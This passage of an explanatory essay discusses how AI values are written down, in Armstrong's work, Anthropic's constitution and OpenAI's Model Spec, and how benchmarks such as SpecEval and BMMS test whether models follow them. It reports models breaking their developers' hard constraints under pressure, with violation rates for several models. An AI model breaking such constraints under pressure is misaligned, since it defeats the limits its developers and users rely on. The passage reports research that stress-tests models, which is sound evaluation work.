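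That judgement relies on values people hold today. A machine in 1776 could have listed "all men", "all men who own property" and "all human beings" as candidates, but it would not have learned to choose the last one by watching how people voted. Armstrong accepts that there is no true essence of human values to discover, and that no theory guarantees that extending them will succeed or fail. He believes "real people being happy" is a fairly simple explanation of the training pictures, second only to explanations about the pictures themselves, and that ruling those out would leave roughly the right goal. He did not prove this, and his work with Mindermann is a reason for caution about relying on simplicity.

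### Values written in ordinary language

AI companies now describe the values they want their models to have in long documents written for both people and models. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but sets a few absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints. It lists equal and fair treatment among many considerations for Claude to weigh, in no particular order, including privacy, autonomy, the protection of vulnerable groups and animal welfare. Words such as "good" and "ethical" have their normal meanings unless Anthropic specifies otherwise, which is close to the proposal to start from concepts that people already use.

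OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules and worked examples. It ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' instructions, and developers' above users'. On fairness, it has called for models to apply consistent reasoning and standards in similar situations. This leaves open which situations count as similar, as does the concept of justice that Rawls thought people share.

The two documents have a lot in common. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues drew on both for 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, respect, justice and protection, which Mahajan and colleagues used in their test. But a list of shared values doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot to help him charge different prices in rich and poor areas. The chatbot would be helpful if it assisted him, but it might be fairer to charge everyone the same price, or to charge poorer people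 less.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models in situations where values conflict in this way. According to Mahajan and colleagues' summary, the tests exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the written principles, and even models trained on the same principles could handle the same situation differently. Strong disagreement between models was good evidence of a problem in the principles themselves. Developers can use such disagreements to find and fill gaps, though each addition makes the document more like the long list of rules that judgement was supposed to replace.

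### Do models follow the documents?

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how well AI models follow the guidelines published by the companies that made them, and found a gap in compliance of nearly 20% between companies. In the main test, the same model answered the questions and judged the answers, so a model that misunderstood a guideline could have approved its own mistakes. But averaging the verdicts of models from three companies produced similar scores.

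*BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break the hard constraints that the researchers identified in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them, but this version was sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec in the test, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, violated 31.7%. Two Claude models violated 22.0% and 23.2%, although Anthropic had no part in writing the constraints. A company's models therefore don't always follow its document better than other companies' models do, and some compliance probably comes from general training in resisting pressure.

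Every model tested complied better with Anthropic's constitution than with the Model Spec, including models from companies that wrote neither. The constitution's rules may just be easier to follow, so we can't use the scores to judge which document describes values better. Hard constraints also leave less to judgement than most of either document. If a model breaks one under pressure, it probably failed to act on a rule it could understand. But when two models disagree about the shopkeeper's prices, both may be applying a reasonable idea of fairness.
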